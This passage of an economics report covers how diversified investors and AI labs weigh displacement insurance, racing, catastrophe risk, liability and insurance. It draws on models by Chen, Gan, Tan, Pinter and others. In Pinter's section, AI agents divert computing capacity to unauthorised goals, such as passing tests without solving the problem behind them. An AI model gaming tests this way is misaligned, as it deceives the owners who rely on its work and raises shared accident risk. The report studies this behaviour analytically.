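In the model, AI shares also return less than other shares in a year without a singularity, 5.8% compared with 9.7%. After 20 such years, with dividends reinvested, $100 grows to $312 in AI shares and $636 in other shares. If the singularity comes later than that, a saver who held other shares is richer even after AI shares jump. With a 1% chance of a singularity each year, the chance that it comes within 20 years is about 18%.

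The protection also weakens as AI companies grow. If AI companies already paid half of all dividends, the same singularity would raise their dividends by 80% instead of 220%.

### A household that would rather stop AI

The paper then examines whether a household with such poor insurance would let AI development continue. In this version, a singularity can also be favourable. The economy still grows by 50%, but the household's share of consumption rises instead of falling. The household can veto AI development, but doing so permanently cuts its consumption by 1%.

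In the numerical example, a singularity has a 1% chance of occurring each year, with a 70% chance of being favourable and a 5% chance of causing extinction. The household has a risk aversion of 10 and starts with 70 of the 100 units of consumption. It receives all 150 units after a favourable singularity and 52.5 after an unfavourable one. The household still vetoes, even though its consumption would be 72% higher on average if it survived.

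It does so because, at a risk aversion of 10, extra consumption soon adds almost nothing to welfare. Going from 70 units to 150 raises the household's welfare by nearly as much as any gain could. Falling to 52.5 lowers it by about 12 times as much. The expected loss is about five times the expected gain. Such a household would refuse any gamble with more than a 7.5% chance of losing a quarter of its consumption, however large the possible gain.

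If the household could trade private AI equity freely, it could give up some of its gain in the good case for protection in the bad one. It would then consume 105 units in either case and would not veto AI development. Economists call AI development efficient in this model because the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Without that trade, nothing in the model makes the winners compensate the losers, so the household's objection is reasonable. The paper suggests that some real calls to slow AI may also arise because people can't trade private AI equity freely.

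The example depends on a risk aversion of 10, which is very high. At 4, the value used for the price table, and even at 8, the same household lets development go ahead. So the example shows that people with badly insured wages could rationally want to stop a technology that raises total output, but it is poor evidence that typical savers want to.

Chen also identifies an error in the general result, Proposition 3. It states that a sufficiently risk-averse household vetoes AI development when it can't trade private AI equity, but that with full access it never vetoes efficient development if the veto costs little enough. The proposition is wrong as written because it includes extinction risk, which Chen's outline should have removed from this part of the model. A household facing that risk might want to block AI even if it could buy every share in every lab. The proposition holds once extinction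 risk is excluded, and the household in the numerical example still vetoes. The agents that tested the paper missed the mistake. Chen adds that the agents should have treated consumption after extinction as undefined instead of zero, and that they overlooked relevant earlier research.

### Taxing the winners

The paper considers government transfers as another form of insurance. The government taxes AI owners after a singularity and gives the money to the household, although some of it is wasted. In the most extreme case, total consumption rises tenfold but the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share, so its consumption halves. With a 30% tax, the household instead consumes 3.5 times what it did before the singularity, even if more than a quarter of the revenue is wasted.

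In the milder case, a 30% tax that loses 15% of its revenue to waste turns the household's 25% loss into a gain of about 10%. A household would need to have saved a good deal beforehand to get the same protection from AI shares, while a tax also helps people who own nothing.

Such a tax would lower AI share prices in the model, even if the companies' dividends stayed the same, because savers would need less insurance. A pension fund that judged the policy by its effect on the portfolio might oppose it, even though it would make the fund's working members safer. Members would also disagree, since a nurse whose job is hard to automate might prefer the higher share price, while a translator might prefer the transfer.

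### What changes when AI labs go public

The private stakes in Chen's model include founders' shares and shares in unlisted companies. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, some of that equity became available to ordinary savers. In theory, this should reduce the premium on other AI shares and weaken the motive to veto. Chen concludes that if households could buy all the private equity, most of the premium that comes from fear of displacement would disappear.

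The listing has moved the economy only slightly in that direction. Index funds will start with only a small stake in Anthropic, and OpenAI's shares remain private. Some of the companies that will profit most from AI may not exist yet, which is the original problem Gârleanu and his co-authors described.

Anthropic's shares can work as insurance even for savers who buy them after the listing, because those savers gain if AI progresses faster than investors expected and profits rise as a result. The shares could fail as insurance if AI cuts wages but competition between labs keeps profits low, because a displaced worker would then lose on her shares as well.

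For most families, the larger obstacle is a lack of savings. If Anthropic's shares rose tenfold, making the company worth almost $16 trillion, a household would need to own about $17,000 of them today to cover the ten-year pay cut. In 2022, the median shareholding family in the poorer half of families had less than that in all its shares.

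## Would an investor who owned every AI lab want a slower race?

The household in Chen's model wanted to stop AI because it couldn't buy stakes in the private labs. An investor who owned every lab would gain nothing when one of its labs beat another, which would give it a different reason to want AI to arrive later.

Suppose three equally matched labs compete for a commercial prize worth $900 billion, and each is worth another $300 billion whichever lab wins. A lab that speeds up alone raises its chance of winning from 33% to 43%, but it also adds four percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that makes all three labs worthless. If only the other two speed up, its chance of winning falls to 25%.

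| | Value of one lab | Value of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | $600 billion | $1,800 billion |
| Only this lab speeds up | $662 billion | $1,728 billion |
| Only the other two speed up | $483 billion | $1,656 billion |
| All three speed up | $528 billion | $1,584 billion |

Each lab does better by speeding up, no matter what the others do. But an investor who owns them all loses about $72 billion each time one speeds up, because one of them will win the $900 billion at any pace, and speeding up makes the catastrophe that would destroy every lab more likely.

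### How the danger builds up

The economist Li Gan quantified this conflict in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) by modelling three labs during the "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Each lab devotes half of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months regardless of how the labs use it, and better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

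The hazard at any moment is

λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of having a model of the current capability in use, which adds up each month. The term k is the danger of training a stronger model that nobody yet understands, which adds up with each gain in capability, however fast it comes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows by 0.086 a month, enough to halve the hazard about every eight months.

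The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period (this H is different from the harm in the owner's inequality). The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets that chance at 75% for a full-speed takeoff, which makes H about 1.39. Three quarters of H comes from the upper half of the capability range, which a lab at full speed crosses in the last three months of the takeoff.

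Going slower gives the labs more safety knowledge by the time they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes them to the risk at each level for longer. Gan defines V, the value of a month, as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, H. At the racing pace, the extra knowledge lowers H by 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by 0.026, so V is about 0.083, or 8.3% a month. One more month would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

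### When a lab accepts another month

In Gan's model, lab n tries to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe. T is the month in which lab n finishes, and r is the discount rate, 0.25% a month. Π is the prize, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth without it. Finishing first raises a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together wins 55% of the time. κ measures how much a head start helps, and Gan sets it at 0.075 per month. The prize's share of the labs' total value, π, is 0.5.

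Now suppose a common rule sets one pace for all N labs, to maximise their total value. The labs always finish together and one of them always wins, so the prize gives no reason to hurry. The only cost of another month is discounting, and the rule accepts the month if

V ≥ r.

A racing lab accepts another month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs, V must be at least 0.25% a month under the common rule and at least 8.3% for a racing lab. The racing lab's threshold is higher because finishing a month earlier gains it 0.25% from discounting and another 2.5% from better odds of winning, while its research causes only a third of the industry's hazard. The month therefore adds a third of V, or about 2.75%, to the danger it faces. At the racing pace, this added danger equals the gains, so the lab has no reason to slow down. The other two labs bear the same extra danger and also lose some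 of their chance at the prize.

Gan solved the model for several ways of setting the pace. The 37-month figure in the third row follows from his formula for arrival dates.

| Who sets the pace | V needed to accept another month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
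| Three racing labs that each count all the hazard from their own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Three separate labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months of delay | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Labs race mainly because speed affects who wins the prize. If it didn't, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, even though each lab would still ignore most of the danger it caused.

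However, Gan didn't measure how much a head start helps. He set this parameter, κ, so that labs facing a 75% chance of catastrophe would still put half of their computing power into research. Real labs may race because they think the danger is much smaller. If so, the prize matters less to them than the model implies.

### Why six per cent is probably too low

Gan's main inputs come from an invented case in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The case has three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which falls to around 40% if outside assessors cap each company's risk. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example". Gan treated the drop from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause and used it to work out how productive safety research is.

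By Gan's formulas, labs under the common rule spend about 64 of the 69 months crossing the lower half of the capability range and about five crossing the upper half, compared with 15 and three in the race. So almost all of the delay comes before the most dangerous models exist. The chance of catastrophe still falls to 6% because the labs have accumulated so much safety knowledge by then. At the halfway point, the hazard for the same model and speed of progress is about one-seventieth of what it is in the race.

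That is plausible only if lessons from weak models still work on much stronger ones. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and the AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. In the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. He also finds that promises to limit both danger and delay are harder to keep if early research is less productive or if its results go out of date.

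If computing power doubles every six months for 69 months, it grows nearly 2,900-fold, and under the common rule almost none of that power goes into building better models. Shareholders might not pay for so many data centres, and with less computing power the takeoff would take even longer.

### From the labs' owner to a universal owner

Gan's common rule maximises the value of the labs alone, and Gan doesn't discuss diversified investors in his papers. But a universal owner faces much the same choice with a larger portfolio at stake, so a version of his condition should apply to it too, although this is an inference from the model rather than one of its results.

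Let c be the monthly cost of delay, as a percentage of the whole portfolio. Assume for now that a catastrophe would destroy the whole portfolio, not only the labs. One more month of delay then raises the portfolio's expected value by about V, through the better chance of survival, and lowers it by c. The owner wants the extra month if

V ≥ c.

Each row of the results table can therefore be read as an owner with a different cost of delay. An owner who loses 0.25% of its portfolio with each month of delay wants a 69-month takeoff, and one who loses 0.75% wants 55 months. Even an owner who loses 2.75% a month wants the takeoff to last about twice as long as it would in a race. An owner would choose the racing pace only if delay cost about 8.3% of the portfolio a month, which compounds to more than 60% in a year.

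The earlier estimate of 1% to 4% a year is roughly 0.1% to 0.3% a month, so in Gan's baseline a universal owner wants something close to the common rule. Gan's discount rate is only 3% a year, but a higher rate changes little. An investor who owned only AI labs and demanded an 8% annual return would lose about 0.65% for each month of delay, and would still want the takeoff to last more than four and a half years.

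In this baseline, if delay costs 0.25% a month, every $100 in the owner's portfolio is worth an expected $25 in the race, $51 with a 12-month delay and $83 under the common rule.

### If the danger is smaller

The $83 depends heavily on the assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan also ran the model with a 25% chance. V at the racing pace is then 1.7% a month, and the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. His formula gives a takeoff of about 48 months. A universal owner would match the racing pace only if delay cost 1.7% of its portfolio a month, or nearly 19% a year, so it would still want the labs to slow down.

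At a 10% chance of catastrophe, V at the racing pace falls to 0.63% a month. At 5% it falls to 0.31%, which matches the highest of the earlier estimates of the cost of delay for an S&P 500 fund. An investor with that cost of delay who put the danger at 5% would be satisfied with the labs' racing pace. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5% to 10%, but the surveys didn't ask specifically about an 18-month takeoff, which is probably more dangerous than a slow one.

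The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. A 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys half of the portfolio leads to nearly the same answer as a 5% chance of one that destroys all of it. Even with Gan's 75%, an owner who loses 0.25% a month would prefer the race to a 69-month takeoff if a catastrophe would destroy less than about 17% of its portfolio. A 12-month delay is easier to justify because it costs only 3% and pays off if a catastrophe would destroy more than about 10% of the portfolio.

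### When delay adds danger

V can also be negative. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, V is negative at every pace, because going slower only leaves the world exposed to dangerous models for longer, and no owner with a positive cost of delay would want to slow down. This result assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. If the finished AI is as dangerous as the models before it, hurrying through the takeoff only postpones the danger.

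A very fast takeoff has a similar but weaker effect. If the takeoff lasts nine months at full speed instead of 18, the same total danger is concentrated into half the time, so each extra month of exposure costs 6.4% instead of 2.6%. V at the racing pace drops to about 4.6%.

No value of κ makes labs choose the assumed racing pace if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. The same is true if a year's pause would leave that chance above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having models in use. In these cases the model fails to explain the labs' behaviour, but what a common owner wants doesn't necessarily change. With the nine-month takeoff, for example, the common rule still stretches the process to 63 months and leaves a 9.8% chance of catastrophe.

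### Customers in the same portfolio

Labs in Gan's game earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, whereas a universal owner earns money from customers and also owns many of them. In a slow takeoff, customers wait longer for better models, but the common rule leaves about 95% of computing power for serving them instead of 45%, so the existing models should become cheaper and easier to get.

Other ways of slowing down would hurt customers more. Gan's companion paper examines labs that do only safety research at first and then follow the development path they would have taken at full speed. They can follow it with a smaller share of their computing power, because the total has grown by then. A lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for research instead of half.

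In one version, the labs put all the spare computing power into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only about 70% as productive as in the baseline. But customers get no service for the first two years and lose 13% of the service's value over five years. If safety research is as productive as in the baseline, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs only seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years.

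The 13% figure understates how bad losing all AI services for two years would be for a universal owner, since many companies in its portfolio now depend on them. The owner should prefer a slowdown that keeps existing models running. As with other externalities, it has no financial reason to count the harm a catastrophe would do to people who own no shares.

### More safety spending without a speed limit

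An owner might find it easier to ask labs to do more safety research than to ask them to slow down. Six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to something similar on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord commits them to internal controls and independent audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

Gan tested what happens if every lab raises its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power. The racing labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, the most that the new safety share allows, and serve no customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It falls to 4% if the labs also follow a common rule on speed. Real labs would probably speed up less than the racing labs do here, because they need revenue from customers to pay for their research. But a universal owner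 that gets labs to do more safety research shouldn't assume that they will keep to their old pace.

### Labs that the investor doesn't own

No investor can set the pace for every lab. OpenAI is still unlisted, US indexes largely exclude Chinese developers, and labs might break antitrust law by agreeing on a common pace.

In Gan's model, if only one of the three labs slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

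Under Gan's payoff formula, the restrained lab has only about a 1% chance of winning the prize and loses roughly a fifth of its expected value. Its two rivals more than double in value, because they are more likely to survive and have one fewer competitor. The three labs' combined value rises by about two thirds. A common owner would therefore want one lab to slow down even if the others did not, although that lab's other shareholders would object. A universal owner might want this even if both rivals were unlisted, because the rest of its portfolio would also be more likely to survive.

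Foreign labs limit how long any delay could last. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. If American labs stopped, it thinks China would need longer than that to catch up, about a year, because Chinese labs learn so much from American models and research. On these estimates, American labs could slow down by at most about a year without falling behind.

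That is why Gan's results have a 12-month limit, under which the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%. The real chance may be higher, because the model leaves out any danger from the Chinese labs themselves. But China might also choose to slow down. The AI Futures Project adds that American labs can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government, so a faster race could give China more capable models.

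A foreign competitor also restores some of the owner's reason to hurry, because a company outside its portfolio could now win the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 10% of the portfolio, a foreign lab has a one-in-four chance of winning it, and a head start helps as much as it does in Gan's model. Each month of delay then costs the owner another 0.14% of its portfolio. That could more than double the cost of delay if that cost is otherwise low, but it's still small compared with 8.3%. This estimate covers only lost profits, so the owner would have more reason to hurry if a foreign victory also threatened the other companies in its portfolio.

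### Does a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter competitors at all. In his model, two rivals choose when to deploy an AI that is safe with probability π and worth V to the winner (here V is a sum of money). Deployment costs I, and a catastrophe costs each of them D. If the winner takes everything, the one that deploys expects

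πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other expects

−(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which position a lab prefers. Each lab prefers to go first once V exceeds I/π. An owner of both labs would add the two lines together and wait until V exceeds [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π.

Suppose two labs are competing to deploy an AI. Deployment costs $100 billion, the AI is 90% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each lab $2 trillion. The labs race to deploy once the AI is worth $111 billion, but an investor who owned both would wait until it's worth $556 billion. If it's worth $300 billion, the lab that deploys expects to lose $30 billion, but it goes ahead because it would expect to lose $200 billion if its rival deployed instead.

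Tan proposes making the winner share the prize. With these numbers, giving the loser 40% would make the labs wait as long as their owner wants, and an equal split would remove any reason to go first. A shareholder with equal stakes in both labs already gains the same amount whichever lab wins, but the executives who decide when to deploy usually don't.

The argument relies on the strong assumption that if one lab waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. If waiting made a catastrophe less likely, D would no longer cancel out. Labs in Gan's model do take part of the danger into account, because each lab's research adds to the hazard.

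*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms may race at an expected loss. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the industry puts more of its resources into speed when more firms are racing. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching advanced AI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

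They are more hopeful than Gan about one company acting alone. If a company can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, they expect its rivals to slow down too, possibly leaving all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down only if the prize is large compared with what the labs are worth without it. If the prize is small, they speed up. An investor would need to know which case applies before pressing a single lab to slow down for its rivals' benefit.

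### When labs can slow down without a common owner

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace and keeps to it, so the labs can't respond to each other as the race goes on. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

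Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's improves. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level with safety research can't sustain a slower pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do.
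- Above (1 − g)α, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is.

In one example, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For each dollar of current yearly profit, a firm is worth 34.5 cents if both firms race and 40 cents if both keep to the safe pace. These values are low because the example uses a very high discount rate. A leading firm that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races again, is worth only 34 cents. Neither firm wants to slow down alone, so both can keep racing.

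An owner of both firms could raise their value by about 16% by getting them to slow down together. Each firm would then have its own reason to keep to the safe pace, because speeding up would restart the race. Below the lower boundary, the owner would also rather the firms race than keep to the safe pace, at least if they stay level, because the extra profit outweighs the danger. Above the upper boundary, the firms can sustain the safe pace without a common owner.

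Slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. A firm can secretly build a more capable model, and by the time its rival notices, the lead is hard to erase. In the middle range, firms may keep to the safe pace only if they discover cheating quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could help them discover it sooner. An investor with shares in several labs could ask each of them to admit such evaluators and publish what they find, without asking any lab to slow down first.

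## What would AI failures cost the portfolio, and do markets charge for the risk?

In the models of racing labs, a catastrophe ends the labs' profits permanently, but most AI failures would leave a damaged economy that still works. An AI-assisted cyberattack might stop payments for a week, a company might lose control of software agents that can move its money, or a fault in one popular model might disrupt thousands of businesses at once. A universal owner would recover from any of these, so it has to weigh a limited loss against the cost of preventing it.

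### A payments failure in portfolio terms

Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, modelled a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system in which the world economy loses $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan. AI could plausibly cause a disruption of this kind, though the scenario isn't specific to AI.

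The American loss equals about 3.3% of one year's GDP. If profits fall by the same percentage as output, companies lose 3.3% of a year's profit, which is 0.17% of the value of a portfolio priced at 20 times profit. Profits usually fall by a larger percentage than output, because companies still pay rent and salaries. Suppose companies absorb half of the lost output, or $550 billion. They would have paid 21% of that in federal tax, so the government loses about $115 billion and shareholders lose $435 billion, or 0.54% of the portfolio. Workers, small businesses and public services bear the other $550 billion.

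Shareholders therefore bear between 12% and 40% of the total loss. An index fund bears a smaller share, because some of the loss falls on shareholders of unlisted companies.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, academics and AI lab staff, warns of a larger scenario. A catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. The report cites the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the $100 billion is a scenario, not a forecast. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the report, sells insurance for AI agents.

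The next table takes "several trillion" to mean $3 trillion, all of it in the United States.

| Lost US output | Portfolio loss if profits fall in step with output | Portfolio loss if companies absorb half |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 trillion | 0.17% | 0.54% |
| $3 trillion | 0.45% | 1.5% |

These are the lasting losses to an owner who doesn't have to sell, though share prices could fall much further for a while. These losses are small because a portfolio's value comes from decades of profits, and the failure damages only a few years of them. A permanent cost can be worse. If every company had to spend 1% of its profit on extra security forever, the portfolio would lose 1% of its value, nearly twice as much as in the harsher version of the Lloyd's scenario.

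Failures of this size are a weak reason to delay AI. Delaying all AI profits by a month costs an S&P 500 portfolio roughly 0.1% to 0.3%, so the delay would have to cut the chance of a 0.54% loss by between 19 and 56 percentage points to be worthwhile. Testing is much easier to justify, because an extra $1 billion of it pays for itself across all shareholders if it lowers the chance of the same loss by about a quarter of a percentage point.

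Diversification offers little protection against a fault in a shared model. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a bank, an airline and a hospital group that depend on the same provider could fail together.

### Who pays when a lab can't

Shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company, so if a lab does more damage than it is worth, its victims bear the rest. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout, who works at AIUC, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that being judgment-proof and hoping for a government bailout both weaken a company's reason to take care.

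Suppose an accident at a lab does $400 billion of harm to others, 30% of it to other listed companies. If the lab has to pay compensation, the victims share the money in proportion to their losses. The investor owns the same fraction of the lab as of every other listed company.

| What the lab pays | Loss to other listed companies | Total portfolio loss | Loss left with households, governments and unlisted firms |
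|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $120 billion | $120 billion | $280 billion |
| $50 billion, all it has | $105 billion | $155 billion | $245 billion |
| $400 billion, the full harm | 0 | $400 billion | 0 |

Suppose the lab could spend $1 billion on safety work that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point. In the middle row, the work saves the lab an expected $500 million, so the lab won't do it. The universal owner saves $1.55 billion and wants the work done. If the lab could pay the damages in full, the work would save it $4 billion and nobody would need to press it to act. Stricter liability also makes the universal owner more careful by moving losses from households into the portfolio.

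Even a lab as valuable as Anthropic might be unable to compensate the victims of a disaster, because most of its value consists of profits that investors expect in future, and the disaster could destroy those profits just as the claims arrived. Victims would also have to establish who was responsible. Rosanes describes the likely dispute, in which a business blames the developer of its agent, and the developer replies that the business set the agent up badly or gave it too much access.

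Trout thinks markets discipline labs better for accidents that harm their customers, who can switch to a competitor, than for accidents that harm people who never bought their products. He also expects a serious accident at one lab to damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Each lab has reason to ignore the damage to its competitors, but an investor who owns them all doesn't.

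His remedy is compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, preferably from a specialised insurer that the leading labs own together. But insurance could make labs more careless, since somebody else pays for accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer inspects the labs closely and charges the riskier ones more.

### What insurers charge today

Insurers aren't yet doing much of this. According to Rosanes, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents may come from ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude the risk. An insurer may therefore have to pay for losses it didn't consider when setting the premium. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

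Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted in the Royal Gazette, found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while traditional policies offered only fragmentary cover. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) finds no clear way yet to assign, price or transfer the losses that agents cause.

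The cyber insurance market would be too small to cover a disaster in any case. Cyber insurers collected about $9.2 billion in premiums in 2022, according to Carrier Management (2023), and the losses in the Lloyd's scenario are about 380 times that amount. McKinsey's *How AI will reshape the economics of insurance* puts the insured share of global cyber costs below 1%.

More insurance would not remove these losses from a market-wide fund, because the fund also owns the listed insurers. When a listed insurer pays a listed bank's claim, money moves from one of the fund's holdings to another. The fund benefits mainly if insurers make accidents rarer, or if their payments keep damaged companies from failing.

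Regulators are still working out how to measure the danger. In May 2026, the UK's insurance regulator ran a three-week exercise that combined cyber disruption, natural catastrophes and a market downturn (KPMG, 2026). By October, the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Rees, 2026).

### When AI agents work on something else

Even without insurance, market prices might restrain misbehaving AI. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, examines this possibility in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026).

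Each company in his model gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent puts some of it into useful work and diverts the rest to a task that the owner never authorised, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent maximises

m × company profit + score from the unauthorised task.

Diversion also makes an economy-wide accident more likely. If X is the total capacity that all agents divert, the chance of an accident is

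q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. An accident leaves people with only a fraction ρ of their income. The m in the agent's objective is the fraction of profit that owners expect to keep after allowing for accidents:

m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q.

Falling wages limit how much capacity the agents divert. When agents divert more, companies have less useful AI for their staff to use, so they hire less and wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer AI make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Since profit is part of the agents' objective, they divert less than they would at the old wage.

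The shared risk weakens this restraint. An accident destroys profits, but it doesn't reduce the score an agent has already earned on the unauthorised task. As accidents become more likely, the expected reward for useful work falls, and agents divert still more.

If this feedback is strong enough, the same economy can have very different stable outcomes. In one deliberately severe example, where an accident destroys 99% of output, agents may settle on diverting either about 3% of capacity or about 87%. By Pinter's formula, an accident has a 14% chance in the first case and is almost certain in the second. A third outcome, with 35% of capacity diverted, is unstable.

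The restraint depends on agents responding to their company's profits. An agent that pursues only its test score would divert the same amount whatever happened to wages.

In Pinter's model, share prices can also be accurate while every company takes too much risk. The market charges for risk in the sense that investors know the chance of an accident and take it into account when they value shares. But each company is too small to change that chance noticeably, so it pays nothing for the danger that its own agents add.

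Share prices may not reflect the risk of an AI accident. Under the preferences Pinter assumes, the price investors pay for a given stream of dividends does not depend on the chance or size of an accident. An accident would reduce dividends, but it would also make people poorer, so they would value each dollar more, and the two effects cancel out. A calm stock market is therefore poor evidence that investors see little risk.

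### Too much AI capacity, or too little

Pinter then lets owners choose how much capacity to install, and finds three reasons they can install too much. First, when all companies expand, they compete for the same workers and push wages up, which makes useful AI work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. Each owner overlooks this because its own expansion barely affects wages. Second, expansion increases diversion and so the chance of an accident, which weakens the agents' incentive to do useful work. Third, expansion increases the expected loss from accidents.

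In Pinter's numerical example, the best level of capacity for society is 14% below the level that investors choose. Pinter doesn't study a universal owner, but his equations suggest that one who counted only profits would want a larger cut in capacity. Such an owner would pay the full cost of new capacity, while part of the extra output went to workers as higher wages, so some of its restraint would be unrelated to safety.

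The result can reverse when the economy has two sectors that need each other's products. In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61% of their capacity and agents at device makers divert 0.25%. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful software work then pays better, and the software agents divert less. This reduction outweighs the extra diversion among device makers, so investors in the example have put too little AI capacity into devices and too much into software.

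A small charge on software companies' AI capacity would therefore raise welfare, while the same charge on device makers would lower it. Expanding the device sector raised welfare in 25 of the 27 combinations of rewards for diversion that Pinter tried, although total diversion fell in only 14. The reduction in total diversion disappears if customers can easily substitute one product for the other. An investor who asked every company to slow its AI spending equally could therefore hold back some companies whose expansion would raise welfare.

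Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for work it hasn't done. More verification doesn't always help. When every company verifies more, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and cancels part of the benefit. Companies would spend slightly too much on verification if there were no shared risk, but with shared risk they could spend too much or too little.

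Moving a little money from new capacity to verification raises welfare in the model. Better control makes up for the smaller amount of AI, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and accidents fall. A universal owner could therefore ask companies to pay for verification by buying fewer chips, which is a more precise request than "spend more on safety".

Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, so he asked language models for plausible values. Four models each gave three assessments of an imagined population of 10,000 software companies. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, that the yearly chance of an economy-wide accident is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and that an accident destroys 10% to 20% of income. At these values, the feedback from shared risk adds almost nothing to diversion.

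Multiplying each answer's chance of an accident by the accident's size gives an expected loss of between 0.01% and 0.24% of income a year. In the model, workers and owners lose the same percentage. If the risk continued every year and each accident reduced only that year's profits, a portfolio would be worth up to about 0.24% less, before allowing for risk aversion.

These numbers follow from the model's mild assumptions, so they are not evidence that the danger is small. Pinter acknowledges that low diversion was largely an input. The language models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply accident probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

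### Safety along the supply chain

Most companies buy their AI from someone else, so safety depends on both the seller and the buyer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing companies. It covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risks.

In the basic model, the companies lose reputation or pay fines when accidents happen, and the provider bears none of these losses. The provider still has a reason to make its AI model safer, because customers will pay higher fees for a safer one. But it has to bargain over those fees, so it captures only part of the gain. Suppose customers pay by subscription, the two sides split the gain equally, and the provider must collect four times as much safety data to make that data twice as useful to customers. By Tsoy's formulas,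 the provider then collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit, as long as its customers still do some safety work of their own. It collects even less if it charges by usage.

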